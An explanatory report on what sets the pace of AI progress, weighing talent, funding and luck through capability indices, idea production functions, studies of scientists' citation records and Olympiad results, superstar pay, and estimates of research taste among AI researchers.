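# What sets the pace of AI progress: talent, funding and chance

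## What "pace" means and how its causes can be weighed

The pace of AI progress is the rate at which the best AI systems become more capable, or at which a given capability becomes cheaper to reach. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn to write text and computer code by adjusting billions of internal numbers to fit a very large set of examples, in a process called training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes their improvement to better algorithms, data and growth in compute (computing power, measured in operations performed or in the chips and time needed to perform them). These inputs depend on the people who do the research, the money that pays for people and chips, and luck in what researchers try and what others notice. Estimating how much each of these contributes requires a measure of pace and a careful definition of "contributes".

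### Measuring the pace

A common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, builds it from the scores of many models on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models score near 100 percent, so Epoch AI combines benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. It estimates a capability for each AI system together with a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. The expected score on a benchmark then rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases.

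The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Neither a score nor a slope means anything alone, but a steeper slope than before indicates faster progress. By that test, progress has sped up. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering), compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* splits the record at April 2024 and finds about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after it.

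When the index first appeared, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of task that a model can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. If that still holds, 14 points a year means a doubling about every four months. The index has the same faults as its benchmarks. Developers can tune a model to do well on familiar tests, and the model's score will then overstate what it can do elsewhere.

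The other usual measure is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute that a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If the same result takes a third of the compute a year later, efficiency has tripled. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give an example in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper on whether AI could speed up its own development. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match it at predicting text by a factor of 700, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

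Estimates for broader capabilities vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a gain of roughly 2 to 6 times a year, based on 2024 research. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho (2026) gives a personal best guess of 10 times, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, also estimates the rate directly by measuring how fast the compute needed to reach fixed levels of capability fell. Its results range from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median around 10, and it considers the method quite unreliable. At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reaches its figure by giving each capability level a subjective weight. Thin data explain much of the spread.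 Developers often keep their training compute secret, benchmarks saturate before they can show a long trend, and a line fitted to a handful of points can have almost any slope.

The share of progress credited to efficiency depends on which estimate of efficiency growth is used. Researchers often multiply efficiency by training compute to get "effective compute", the amount that a developer using the old methods would have needed to get the same result. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about 5 times a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows 15-fold, and efficiency accounts for 41 percent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, its share is 59 percent.

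Even that division assumes that efficiency and compute grow independently of each other, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the older LSTM at different scales of training. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16, according to Ho's report of the results. Extrapolating to the largest models, Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data could account for most of the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2023. The extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, and the experiments leave out better data and the later stages of training, so it is suggestive at best. If it is right, some of the progress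 that seems to come from many new ideas came from using more compute with a few older ones.

### Talent, funding and chance

Talent is the ability of the people who do the research. It includes research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth the effort. Funding is money and the salaries, data and compute it pays for. Chance is whatever neither researchers nor funders could have foreseen or controlled, such as whether a promising idea works or an influential colleague reads a paper.

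These causes overlap because laboratories use funding to hire talent. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier laboratories, the companies and institutes that train some of the world's most capable models, grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. If the richest laboratories also attract the most able people, anyone comparing laboratories will credit talent with some of the progress that funding produced, or the reverse.

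Luck also affects funding. Laboratories pay for their work largely with outside investment rather than revenue, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, so their budgets depend on what investors expect of them. A team whose gamble succeeds can raise money for more attempts, while an equally able team whose gamble fails may not get another. Sociologists use the term cumulative advantage for this process, in which early success brings resources that make later success more likely. An observer a few years later will see a well-funded team with good results and may attribute the results to the funding.

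### The idea production function

Economists describe research with an idea production function, a formula that gives the rate of new discoveries from research inputs and the stock of existing ideas. One form suited to AI is:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

- A is the stock of ideas, which in AI research usually means algorithmic efficiency.
- dA/dt is the amount by which A grows per unit of time.
- L is research labour: the number of researchers, adjusted for their ability.
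- K is research compute, the computing power that goes into experiments as opposed to final training runs or serving users.
- F is the rule that combines K and L into a single quantity of research effort.
- λ (lambda) governs how strongly discoveries respond to effort. With λ below one, doubling the effort less than doubles the discoveries, for instance because teams duplicate one another's work.
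- φ (phi) governs how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if old discoveries serve as tools, and negative if they mainly use up the easy finds.
- θ (theta) is a scaling factor for everything else that makes research more or less productive.

Talent enters the formula through L, and perhaps also through θ if good taste makes every experiment more informative. Funding enters through K and L. The formula has no term for chance because it describes an average, and real discoveries vary around it.

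The exponents φ and λ are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. If λ is 0.6, one percent more research effort raises the number of discoveries a year by about 0.6 percent, and 10 percent more effort raises it by 5.9 percent. Doubling the effort raises it by 52 percent, since 2^0.6 is 1.52.

Dividing the formula by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, θ · A^(φ−1) · F^λ. When φ is below one, constant effort produces ever slower percentage growth, so steady growth requires ever more effort. Cunningham and colleagues note that economists have found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and that studies of software and AI algorithms suggest the same will hold there unless AI itself begins to add to the research effort. When growth is steady, the return to research, which is the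 growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, equals λ/(1−φ). In their rough calibration, efficiency and effort both triple each year, so the return is 1. If efficiency instead grows tenfold each year, as Ho guesses, the return is about 2.1, so uncertainty about the growth rate of efficiency carries over in full to the estimated return.

### Share, effect and necessity

Someone who asks how much talent or money matters may be asking what share of the differences between researchers or laboratories it explains, what one more unit of it would do (its marginal effect), or whether progress could happen without it. The answers can differ widely. If every laboratory in a country had exactly the same number of chips, compute would explain none of the differences between them. Ten percent more chips might still help them all, and nobody could train a model without chips.

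An input can also be strictly necessary even if adding more of it has little effect. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory spends its research budget as efficiently as possible, the elasticity of research effort to an input equals that input's share of the spending. They also cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If that share held for research as a whole, 10 percent more staff would add only about 3 percent to research effort. Yet if F multiplies its inputs, as in F = K^(2/3) · L^(1/3), effort falls to zero without researchers, whereas if F adds K and L, compute alone could sustain some research. Which form is closer to the truth depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Attempts to estimate it for AI research have so far been inconclusive.

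Studies of scientists most often report the share of differences that a cause explains, a figure that is easy to misread. Suppose the logarithm of a researcher's output is the sum of independent terms for talent, funding and chance. (Logarithms turn a product of causes into a sum.) Suppose also that the terms have variances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Variances of independent terms add up, so the total is 1.0 and talent explains 50 percent of it.

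If a funder now gives everybody the same budget, the funding variance drops to zero, the total variance drops to 0.7, and talent's share rises to 0.5/0.7, or 71 percent. Nobody has become more talented, and one extra unit on the talent scale still multiplies output by 2.7.

| Population | Talent variance | Funding variance | Chance variance | Talent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All researchers | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 50% |
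| Same, with equal funding | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 71% |
| Staff of nearly equal talent | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 9% |

The bottom row shows a laboratory that hires only from a narrow band of very able people. Talent explains 9 percent of the differences among its staff, although their ability may be the main reason the laboratory does well. So any figure for how much talent explains applies only to a particular population under particular conditions. A percentage from a study of physicists will apply to an AI laboratory only if talent, money and luck are spread in similar proportions there. This is also true of estimates based on the Q factor, a fixed number by which each scientist is supposed to multiply the luck of every project.

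Independence is also a simplifying assumption. If abler researchers receive more money, the talent and funding terms rise together. If their covariance is 0.1, the total variance becomes 1.2, of which 0.2, or a sixth, belongs to talent and funding jointly. These figures alone cannot determine how much of that share is due to each. Finding out requires an experiment or a natural experiment, in which an event outside the researchers' control changes funding for some people and not for comparable others.

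### Luck in a career and luck in a field

The chance term in the example has a variance of 0.2, so its standard deviation is about 0.45. A researcher whose luck is one standard deviation above average produces 1.56 times as much as someone with average luck, and one whose luck is one standard deviation below average produces 0.64 times as much. Two people with the same ability and budget can therefore differ in output by a factor of 2.4, which is enough to decide who gets a job.

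A field's output is the sum of many people's work, so their good and bad luck largely cancels out. In the example, luck makes a single researcher's output vary by about 47 percent of its average (one standard deviation). For 10,000 such researchers with independent luck and otherwise equal prospects, the total varies by about 0.5 percent. Chance can therefore determine who makes a discovery and who gets the credit while hardly changing how much the field finds in a year.

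Luck does not cancel out when it affects everybody in the same way. A chip shortage affects all laboratories at once, as does a shared belief in an approach that turns out not to work, and adding more researchers does not average these out. Luck also fails to cancel out when a few contributions make up most of the total. If two discoveries each make up half of a field's progress, and luck affects the size of each as much as it did a single researcher's output, the total varies by 33 percent however many people work in the field. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that two changes produced most of the measured gain in efficiency over six years, AI may be closer to this case than to the one with 10,000 equal contributors. Whether luck then set the pace depends on how soon somebody else would have made those two changes if the people who made them had failed.

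## How much scientists differ, and how much of that is luck

The variances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for talent, funding and chance were only illustrative. Real ones have to come from scientists' publication records, which show very unequal output. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of each author in an index of chemistry and a history of physics. The number of authors with n papers fell roughly as 1/n², a pattern now called Lotka's law. For every 100 authors with one paper there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, the 5 percent of authors with more than ten write 44 percent of the papers.

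Lotka's counts leave out everyone who never published. William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, included such people when he studied the staff of large laboratories in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957). Some staff published at least fifty times as fast as others, a far wider gap than that between fast and slow runners over a mile. Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, describes a typical case from these data in which more than a third of the staff published nothing over four years and a very small fraction wrote a large part of the papers.

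### Multiplied skills

Shockley's explanation was that a paper has to clear a series of hurdles. The ecologist Brian McGill, in *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, reproduces his list of eight. A scientist must think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, profit from criticism, submit the paper to a journal, and persist with the changes the journal asks for. If p₁ is the chance of clearing the first hurdle, p₂ the chance of clearing the second and so on, the rate of publishing is proportional to their product:

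rate ∝ p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · … · p₈

Someone who is 50 percent above average at each of the eight steps then publishes 1.5⁸, or 25.6, times as much as the average scientist. A 63 percent advantage at each step produces a fiftyfold difference. Because the chances multiply, a scientist who is average at seven steps but has a tenth of the usual chance at the eighth publishes a tenth as much as the average.

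The logarithm of output is the sum of the logarithms of the eight factors. A sum of many independent terms tends towards the bell-shaped normal distribution, so the logarithm of output should be roughly normal. Output then has a roughly lognormal distribution, with a long tail of very productive people, even though nobody is extraordinary at any one step.

Readers of McGill's article objected that scientists collaborate, so a poor writer with good ideas can team up with someone who writes well. They also argued that cumulative advantage could produce the same long tail without large differences in skill.

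Lotka's formula and Shockley's can describe the same data, even though they look incompatible. On a graph with logarithmic axes, Lotka's law is a straight line, while a lognormal is a curve whose slope at output x is −1 − (ln x − μ)/σ², where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of ln x. When σ² is large, the slope changes slowly, so a stretch of the curve looks straight. Montroll and Shlesinger built on Shockley's argument in *On 1/f noise and other distributions with long tails* (1982), showing that a wide lognormal can look like a 1/x distribution. At higher outputs the slope steepens and passes through Lotka's value of −2.

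Unequal output does not prove unequal ability. In *How much do people differ in productivity?*, a review of the research, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours points out that a lottery produces a few enormous winners although every ticket has the same chance. The distribution of output could help identify the cause of the inequality, since *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, by Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, ties each of four families of distributions to its own mechanism. In practice, however, the families are hard to tell apart. 80,000 Hours concluded that lognormals usually fit somewhat better than power laws, but that the data are often insufficient to decide between them.

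### When the best paper comes

Repeated results from the same people can help separate ability from luck. A lasting difference between two scientists should show up in most of their papers, while luck changes from one paper to the next. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) applied this idea in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*. They began with 236,884 physicists who published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010, but their main results concern 2,887 of them, all with careers of at least 20 years, at least ten papers, and at least one paper every five years. They measured a paper's impact by its citations from other *Physical Review* papers in its first ten years. A second data set covered 24,630 scientists in biology, chemistry, cognitive science, ecology, economics and neuroscience.

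Most physicists published their most cited paper within 20 years of their first because that is when they wrote most of their papers. Sinatra and colleagues randomly shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers, keeping the number and dates of the papers the same. The most cited papers came at the same times in the shuffled careers as in the real ones, so the early peak is not evidence that creativity fades with age.

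A scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be any paper in their career, from the first to the last. Sinatra and colleagues call this the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, and John Fenn won one for work he did after Yale had forced him to retire. Citations per paper do not build up before the most cited one or rise after it. The rule held in the other six disciplines, in different decades, and for people who published alone as well as in teams.

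It concerns only the order of papers within a career, so it is compatible with large differences between scientists. To test for such differences, Sinatra and colleagues first built a model in which every physicist's papers draw their citations from the same distribution, and physicists differ only in how many papers they write. This model reproduces the timing of the best paper but fails to match the data in two other ways. Citations to a physicist's most cited paper rise faster with the number of papers they write than the model predicts, and when a physicist has one very highly cited paper, their other papers also tend to be well cited.

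### The Q model

Their second model adds one number per scientist:

impact = Q · p

Here p is the potential of a project, which each scientist draws at random from a distribution common to everyone. Q is the factor by which a particular scientist multiplies p, and it stays the same for their whole career. Scientists need both a high Q and a lucky draw to write a very highly cited paper, but an unlucky draw is enough to give any of them a poorly cited one.

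Sinatra and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.21 for log Q and 0.93 for log p, using natural logarithms, with no covariance between them. (A figure caption in the paper gives the variance of log Q as 0.46, but that is the square root of 0.21, so it is evidently the standard deviation.) The total variance for a single paper is 0.21 + 0.93 = 1.14, and Q accounts for 18 percent of it.

Luck matters less over a career than in a single paper. Taking the geometric mean of a scientist's citation counts amounts to averaging their logarithms, and averaging n independent draws divides their variance by n. With fifty papers, the variance due to luck falls to 0.93/50, or 0.019, while the variance of Q stays at 0.21 because a scientist's Q is the same in every paper. Q then accounts for 0.21/0.229, or 92 percent, of the total variance.

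| Outcome compared between scientists | Variance from Q | Variance from luck | Q's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paper | 0.21 | 0.93 | 18% |
| Geometric mean of 5 papers | 0.21 | 0.19 | 53% |
| Geometric mean of 20 papers | 0.21 | 0.05 | 82% |
| Geometric mean of 50 papers | 0.21 | 0.02 | 92% |
| Best of 50 papers | 0.21 | about 0.20 | about 51% |

The bottom row matters because people often remember scientists for one discovery. Luck accounts for about half of the differences between scientists' best papers, even among scientists who have each written fifty, because the maximum of fifty random draws varies much more than their average.

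Suppose one physicist's log Q is a standard deviation above the mean and another's is a standard deviation below, so the first physicist's Q is 2.5 times the second's. If each publishes one paper, the second physicist's paper will be cited more about one time in four. If each publishes fifty, the chance that the second physicist's papers have the higher geometric mean of citations is about one in a million.

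If Q measured ability, its lognormal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.46, would give the top 1 percent of physicists about 3 percent of the total and the top 10 percent about 21 percent. That is close to what 80,000 Hours reports for many ordinary jobs, where the top 1 percent produce 3 to 4 percent of the output and the top 10 percent about a quarter. Physicists with a high Q also write more papers. The correlation is about 0.34 on the logarithmic scale, stronger than the slight association Sinatra and colleagues describe. Multiplying Q by the number of papers raises the top 1 percent's share to 7 percent and the top 10 percent's to a third. So the heavy tail comes mainly from the number of papers and from luck.

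Writing more papers helps most when Q is high. In the model, a physicist with a Q of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers to expect a best paper with 30 citations, whereas a physicist with a Q of 10 who writes as many can expect one with 250. Doubling the number of papers adds about 7 citations to the first physicist's best paper and more than 50 to the second's.

Q was also stable over a career. Sinatra and colleagues estimated it separately for the first and second halves of the careers of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers each. For 95 percent of them, the two estimates differed by no more than chance would explain. Ranking scientists by Q also picked out Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations or by their most cited paper, and ranking them by number of papers did worst.

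### Whether Q is talent

Only the product Q · p is observable, so the data don't establish that Q is talent and p is luck. A physicist who always chooses projects with twice the usual potential would have the same record as one who chooses ordinary projects and makes twice as much of them. Research taste, if a scientist has it consistently, is therefore counted in Q, and the finding that p is unrelated to Q does not show that everyone picks projects equally well.

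The luck term has the opposite problem because it includes everything that varies among one person's papers. A physicist who writes one ambitious paper and nine routine ones may know which is which, but the model counts the difference as luck. The 82 percent it assigns to luck for a single paper is therefore best read as an upper limit.

Simkin, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, goes further and doubts that talent is needed to explain the data. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (Simkin, 2021) starts from earlier studies of misprints in reference lists. The same misprint often appears in many papers, and Simkin and a co-author had used this repetition to estimate that scientists copy about 80 percent of their citations from other papers' lists. In his simulation, 1,000 scientists of equal ability each publish 25 papers. The first citations go to papers at random.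 In later rounds, scientists mostly copy earlier citations, and the probability of copying one is proportional to the logarithm of the total number of citations its author has received so far. One citation in ten goes to a random paper by the citing scientist.

Simkin ran each simulation for 20 rounds, which represent ten years, and then looked at the 25 most cited papers. If luck were independent from paper to paper, there would be a 0.2 percent chance that any scientist had three of them. In over half of the runs, at least one scientist had three or more. The simulation also produced distributions similar to those that Sinatra and colleagues had taken as evidence for Q. So fame that leads to more fame can make scientists look consistently gifted.

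Simkin also reports a mistake in how they compared a scientist's most cited paper with the rest of their work. They should have fixed the average of the rest and calculated the expected maximum, but for the random model they fixed the maximum and calculated the expected average. On his simulated data, the corrected random model still fits worse than the Q model, though by a much smaller margin. The evidence for lasting differences between physicists does not depend on that comparison, however. A typical physicist in the sample wrote about 28 papers. If all papers came from one distribution, chance would give the career averages a variance of about 1.14/28, or 0.04, and the estimated variance of log Q is five times that.

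Growing fame is a more doubtful explanation for those differences. In Simkin's model, scientists publish everything at the start, so there are no early and late papers to compare. In a real career, fame that builds up should help later papers more than earlier ones. Sinatra and colleagues found no such trend after accounting for the number of papers, and Q hardly changed between the two halves of a career. This is evidence against fame being the main source of Q, unless its effect levels off very early.

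A more serious alternative to the talent explanation is that some scientists have an advantage from their first paper onwards. A physicist who trains under a famous supervisor, joins a prestigious department and stays in a heavily cited subfield may have a high and stable Q for those reasons alone. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how Q depends on education, institution, gender or the size of a research community, and that the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected such things. They found that leaving out individual co-authors made little difference to Q, and that dividing the credit for joint papers required only slightly different parameters. One brilliant colleague is therefore unlikely to explain a high Q, but the help of a whole department still might.

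Their main sample is also very selective. The 2,887 physicists are about 1 percent of those in the database, and all stayed in research for decades. Many people with a low Q or bad luck early on had left. As with the laboratory that hires only from a narrow band of able people, this selection can make lasting differences between scientists look smaller than they are among everyone who starts out.

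### What citations measure

All of these results use citations, and scientists cite papers for many reasons besides quality. Simkin recounts how a publisher's template for conference papers included an invented reference to show the correct style, and about 400 papers cited it. A study of retracted articles in radiation oncology found that 92 percent of later references to them treated them as legitimate.

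Citation counts also miss some great achievements. Simkin checked a list of the 100,000 most cited scientists for winners of the two best-known mathematics prizes. The list included 6 of 22 Abel Prize winners and 22 of 60 Fields medallists, but not Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobel laureates did better, with 90 of 97 recent winners on the list, but only 45 of them were among the top 6,000.

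The comparison puts mathematicians at a disadvantage, because fewer than 1 percent of them made the list. Among Abel winners, 27 percent did, about 29 times the share expected by chance, and Simkin accepts that citing cannot be completely random. Q's success in identifying Nobel laureates also suggests this, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because prize committees know which scientists are famous and may be influenced by the same reputations that attract citations.

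Dashun Wang, who co-wrote the Q paper, said in Kellogg Insight's *Why a Scientist's Big Break May Be Just Around the Corner* (2016) that a high Q means someone is good at turning a topic into a paper that attracts attention, not necessarily that they are a better researcher. This narrower reading fits the evidence better than equating Q with talent.

### Talent before the career starts

Measuring ability before a career begins avoids part of this problem, because a teenager has no citations, department or scientific reputation yet. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, used results from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Each country sends up to six students, who solve six new problems worth seven points each. Agarwal and Gaule followed all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000, including those who later left mathematics.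 By "talent" they mean the ability to solve problems as a teenager, whether innate or gained through practice.

The average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11. Among participants from the same country, and allowing for the year of the contest, each additional point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6 percent more publications and 4.3 percent more citations. Compounded over a standard deviation, that is about a third more publications and 60 percent more citations. Part of the difference in publications and citations reflects who became a mathematician at all, since only 22 percent of participants earned a doctorate in the subject.

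The contrast is starker at the very top, where Agarwal and Gaule calculate that an Olympiad gold medallist is fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten best mathematics departments. But only about 0.2 percent of the Olympiad participants in their study, or some nine people, won one, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

A high score might also help because a medal impresses universities. But medals depend only on total points, and points on the hardest problems predicted later achievement better than points on the easy ones, which suggests that medals are not the whole explanation. Luck on the day adds noise to the scores and makes talent look less important than it is. Even so, solving a set problem in a few hours is only one part of research, and Agarwal and Gaule stress that many good mathematicians never excelled at contests.

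Agarwal and Gaule's data also show that equally talented people can achieve different amounts depending on their circumstances. Participants from low-income countries scored slightly higher than those from rich ones. But at the same score, participants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics and about half as likely to earn one from a top department. They also had about 29 percent fewer publications and 43 percent fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule report these gaps as 34 and 56 percent, which are differences on a logarithmic scale rather than exact percentages. Coming from a low-income country was associated with as large a loss as scoring 13 points lower in the contest, which is more than a standard deviation.

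One possible reason is that poorer countries tend to have weaker universities. Another is that a talented student without family money may choose a career that pays sooner. Participants from these countries may also train harder for the contest and so have less ability than their scores suggest, although rich countries have better training camps and materials. Medallists from low-income and lower middle-income countries were no more likely than other medallists to show up in other academic fields or in visible jobs in industry, so there is no sign that they had moved to another science.

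Agarwal and Gaule roughly estimate that Olympiad participants would have produced about 10 percent more publications and received 17 percent more citations if those from low- and middle-income countries had done as well as those from rich countries with the same scores. The estimate covers only people who reached the Olympiad. Rich countries have about 15 percent of the world's population but supplied 48 percent of the participants and 64 percent of the gold medallists. Much of the lost talent is probably among people who never had the chance to take part.

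## How much AI researchers differ

Frontier laboratories keep many of their results secret, so counting citations, as Sinatra and colleagues did for physicists, would miss much of what their staff contribute. Direct tests of ability also miss much of the work. The research engineering problems in METR's RE-Bench are small and isolated, while work at a frontier laboratory can involve millions of lines of code, vague goals and a lot of coordination. Pay is easier for outsiders to see, and it varies enormously.

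### What pay reveals

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that postdocs, who hold temporary university research jobs after a doctorate, earn about $50,000 a year. Most researchers at frontier laboratories earn roughly $1 million, and the best paid earn over $30 million, or 600 times as much as a postdoc. These are rough figures from May 2026. The highest is the least certain because it comes from news reports, which tend to cover unusual offers.

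The best AI researchers are paid hundreds of times as much as a postdoc, but Epoch AI argues that large pay gaps would appear even if they were only slightly better. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained why in 1981, describing what is now called the superstar effect. Small differences in ability produce large differences in pay when one person's work can reach a very large market and several less able people can't replace that person. Hearing several mediocre singers, Rosen wrote, "does not add up to a single outstanding performance". The Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* also uses singers as an example. Before the phonograph, the best singer most people heard was a local one, but recordings let Enrico Caruso reach listeners worldwide.

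American wage data fit this pattern. An actor at the 90th percentile of pay earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the ratio for truck drivers is only 1.4. Any number of people can watch the same film, but a driver serves one customer at a time.

AI research seems to meet both of Rosen's conditions. Almost a billion people use ChatGPT, and OpenAI serves them with the same few models, so one researcher's improvement can reach all of them at once. Laboratories also have limited compute for experiments, so hiring more people does not let them test many more ideas.

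In a made-up example, a 10 percent difference in ability could produce a 21-fold difference in pay. A laboratory that earns $20 billion a year has one vacancy. A good researcher would raise its revenue by 1 percent, or $200 million, and a slightly better one would raise it by 1.1 percent, or $220 million. If many people are equally good, competition among them may keep the good researcher's salary at $1 million. If nobody else matches the better researcher and rival laboratories are bidding, that person's salary can rise by the extra $20 million, to $21 million.

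Economists don't fully agree on what drives the effect. *Substitution and superstars* (Perri, 2014) argues that Rosen's model works even if quantity can replace quality, because the most talented people in it earn disproportionately more by producing more. In Perri's own model, wage rates themselves rise ever faster with talent, and it does matter that lesser talent is a poor replacement. Perri's model seems closer to AI research, because a researcher with one employer cannot sell the same work to many buyers. The model also allows for chance in what people produce.

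Pay also depends on things other than ability. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rival laboratories have not run, and many manage teams. Laboratories that believe they are racing for an enormous prize may pay a great deal for a slightly better chance of winning. Epoch AI gives this explanation for the $100 million packages that Meta reportedly offered to OpenAI researchers. Laboratories may also overestimate how much individual ability matters.

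Pay is therefore better evidence of whom employers want than of how much better those people are. Even the ranking is uncertain, because employers judge people partly by past successes, which depend partly on luck. The size of the gap in ability matters for forecasts of AI that does its own research. If the best researchers were 100 times as good as the average, software that could imitate one of them would speed up research far more than software that imitated an average one. That advantage would be much smaller if most of the pay gap comes from the superstar effect.

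### Research taste

Epoch AI gives an example of how a small advantage can matter. A laboratory can run ten large experiments at a time. One researcher learns something from three of them and another from only two, so the first is 1.5 times as productive. Hiring more people like the second researcher hardly helps, because they all learn from the same two experiments. The laboratory can get the third insight only by hiring the better researcher.

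This conclusion depends on the weaker researchers all missing the same insight. If each of them instead found two of the three insights at random, one researcher would miss any given insight with probability 1/3, and two would both miss it with probability 1/9. Two researchers would then find 3 × 8/9, or about 2.7, insights on average, and three would find about 2.9, so having more researchers would almost make up for their lower quality. People who trained in similar ways and read the same papers may well overlook the same things, but Epoch AI presents its example as an illustration and gives no evidence that they do. The apple-picking model of AI research, which Epoch AI also mentions, assumes that researchers search independently.

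The better researcher in this example has more research taste. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, discussed the idea in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about research on AI risk. By taste he means skill in interpreting experiments as well as in choosing them, while coding covers the work of implementing them. The project's model combines them as follows:

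research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput is the number of experiments a laboratory can run, which depends on coding and compute. A researcher with five times as much research taste gets five times as much value from the same experiments.

Research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas to test, matters most when experiments are scarce. If a laboratory has 1,000 ideas, of which 100 would work, and enough compute to test 100, choosing at random will find about 10 that work. A researcher whose choices succeed twice as often will find about 20. If the laboratory could test all 1,000, both methods would find all 100, and taste would only affect how soon they were found.

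Extra programmers cannot do the same for a laboratory that is short of compute. They can prepare experiments faster, but the chips are already in use. Lifland recalled that, in the project's model, unlimited coding labour would make research about 15 times faster, with compute and taste preventing further gains. He expects better taste to reach its limit later, although it must have one too.

A single number for taste leaves out how its usefulness can change over time and which other skills a researcher has. Researchers learn from earlier experiments which new ones look promising, so their taste may become less useful as the field moves to new methods. Epoch AI also points out that some people are good at coordinating large numbers of chips, others at engineering, and others at inventing algorithms. If these skills multiply one another, as the steps do in Shockley's account of publishing,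 overall ability could still be heavy-tailed.

### An estimate of the spread

The AI Futures Project estimates that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, the best in a thousand, has about 3.7 times the research taste of the median researcher. This estimate comes mostly from surveys, according to AXRP's interview with Lifland. The surveys asked, for example, how much the best researcher at an AI company differs in taste from the median one. The project checks the shape of the distribution using a survey with 12 respondents.

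Like Q, taste has a lognormal distribution in the project's model. The 99.9th percentile of log taste is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so the standard deviation is ln(3.7)/3.1, or 0.42, and each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. For physicists, the standard deviation of log Q was 0.46, which would put the 99.9th percentile of Q at 4.1 times the median. The two standard deviations are surprisingly close, given that one comes from opinions and the other from citations. But taste and Q are different things, and both estimates describe people who were already highly selected, so the match may be a coincidence.

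A ratio of 3.7 is also much smaller than the pay gap within frontier labs, as one would expect from the superstar effect. The best paid people there earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues. As with Q, the top 1 percent of researchers would have only about 3 percent of the total.

Twelve people are a small sample, and they gave opinions about something hard to observe. Nobody knows what a laboratory would have discovered if someone else had chosen its experiments. Respondents may also infer taste from success and so mistake some luck for taste.

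The project also applies the scale to AI systems with better taste than any human, to forecast how much they would speed up research. If three standard deviations multiply taste by 3.7, nine would multiply it by 3.7³, or about 50. Using 3.1 instead of three gives about 45. The extrapolation cubes any proportional error in the human estimate, so a ratio of 3 instead of 3.7 would give 27, and a ratio of 5 would give 125.

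A critic who had discussed the model with its developers had no idea whether someone nine standard deviations above the median could really find ideas 50 times as good. Human examples couldn't settle the question, because in a normal distribution only about one person in nine billion billion is that far above the median. The project replied that the full model includes limits on taste, which slow its growth at high levels, and that multiplying by the same factor for each standard deviation seems to work within the human range. In the survey, the gain per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top was about the same as between the median and the top. The ratio of the two gains was 0.95 or 1.01, depending on the assumed number of researchers. With only 12 answers, the survey weakly supports the formula for people, and it doesn't test anything beyond the best human.

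The same critic questioned the model's use of the average taste of everyone in the company. Under that method, the top 0.3 percent, with 3.7 times the median taste, would contribute only about 1 percent of the total. But these people can set the direction for hundreds of others, so their taste affects far more experiments than their own. The developers accepted that a plain average might be wrong but had not had time to replace it.

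### Whether others can recognise taste

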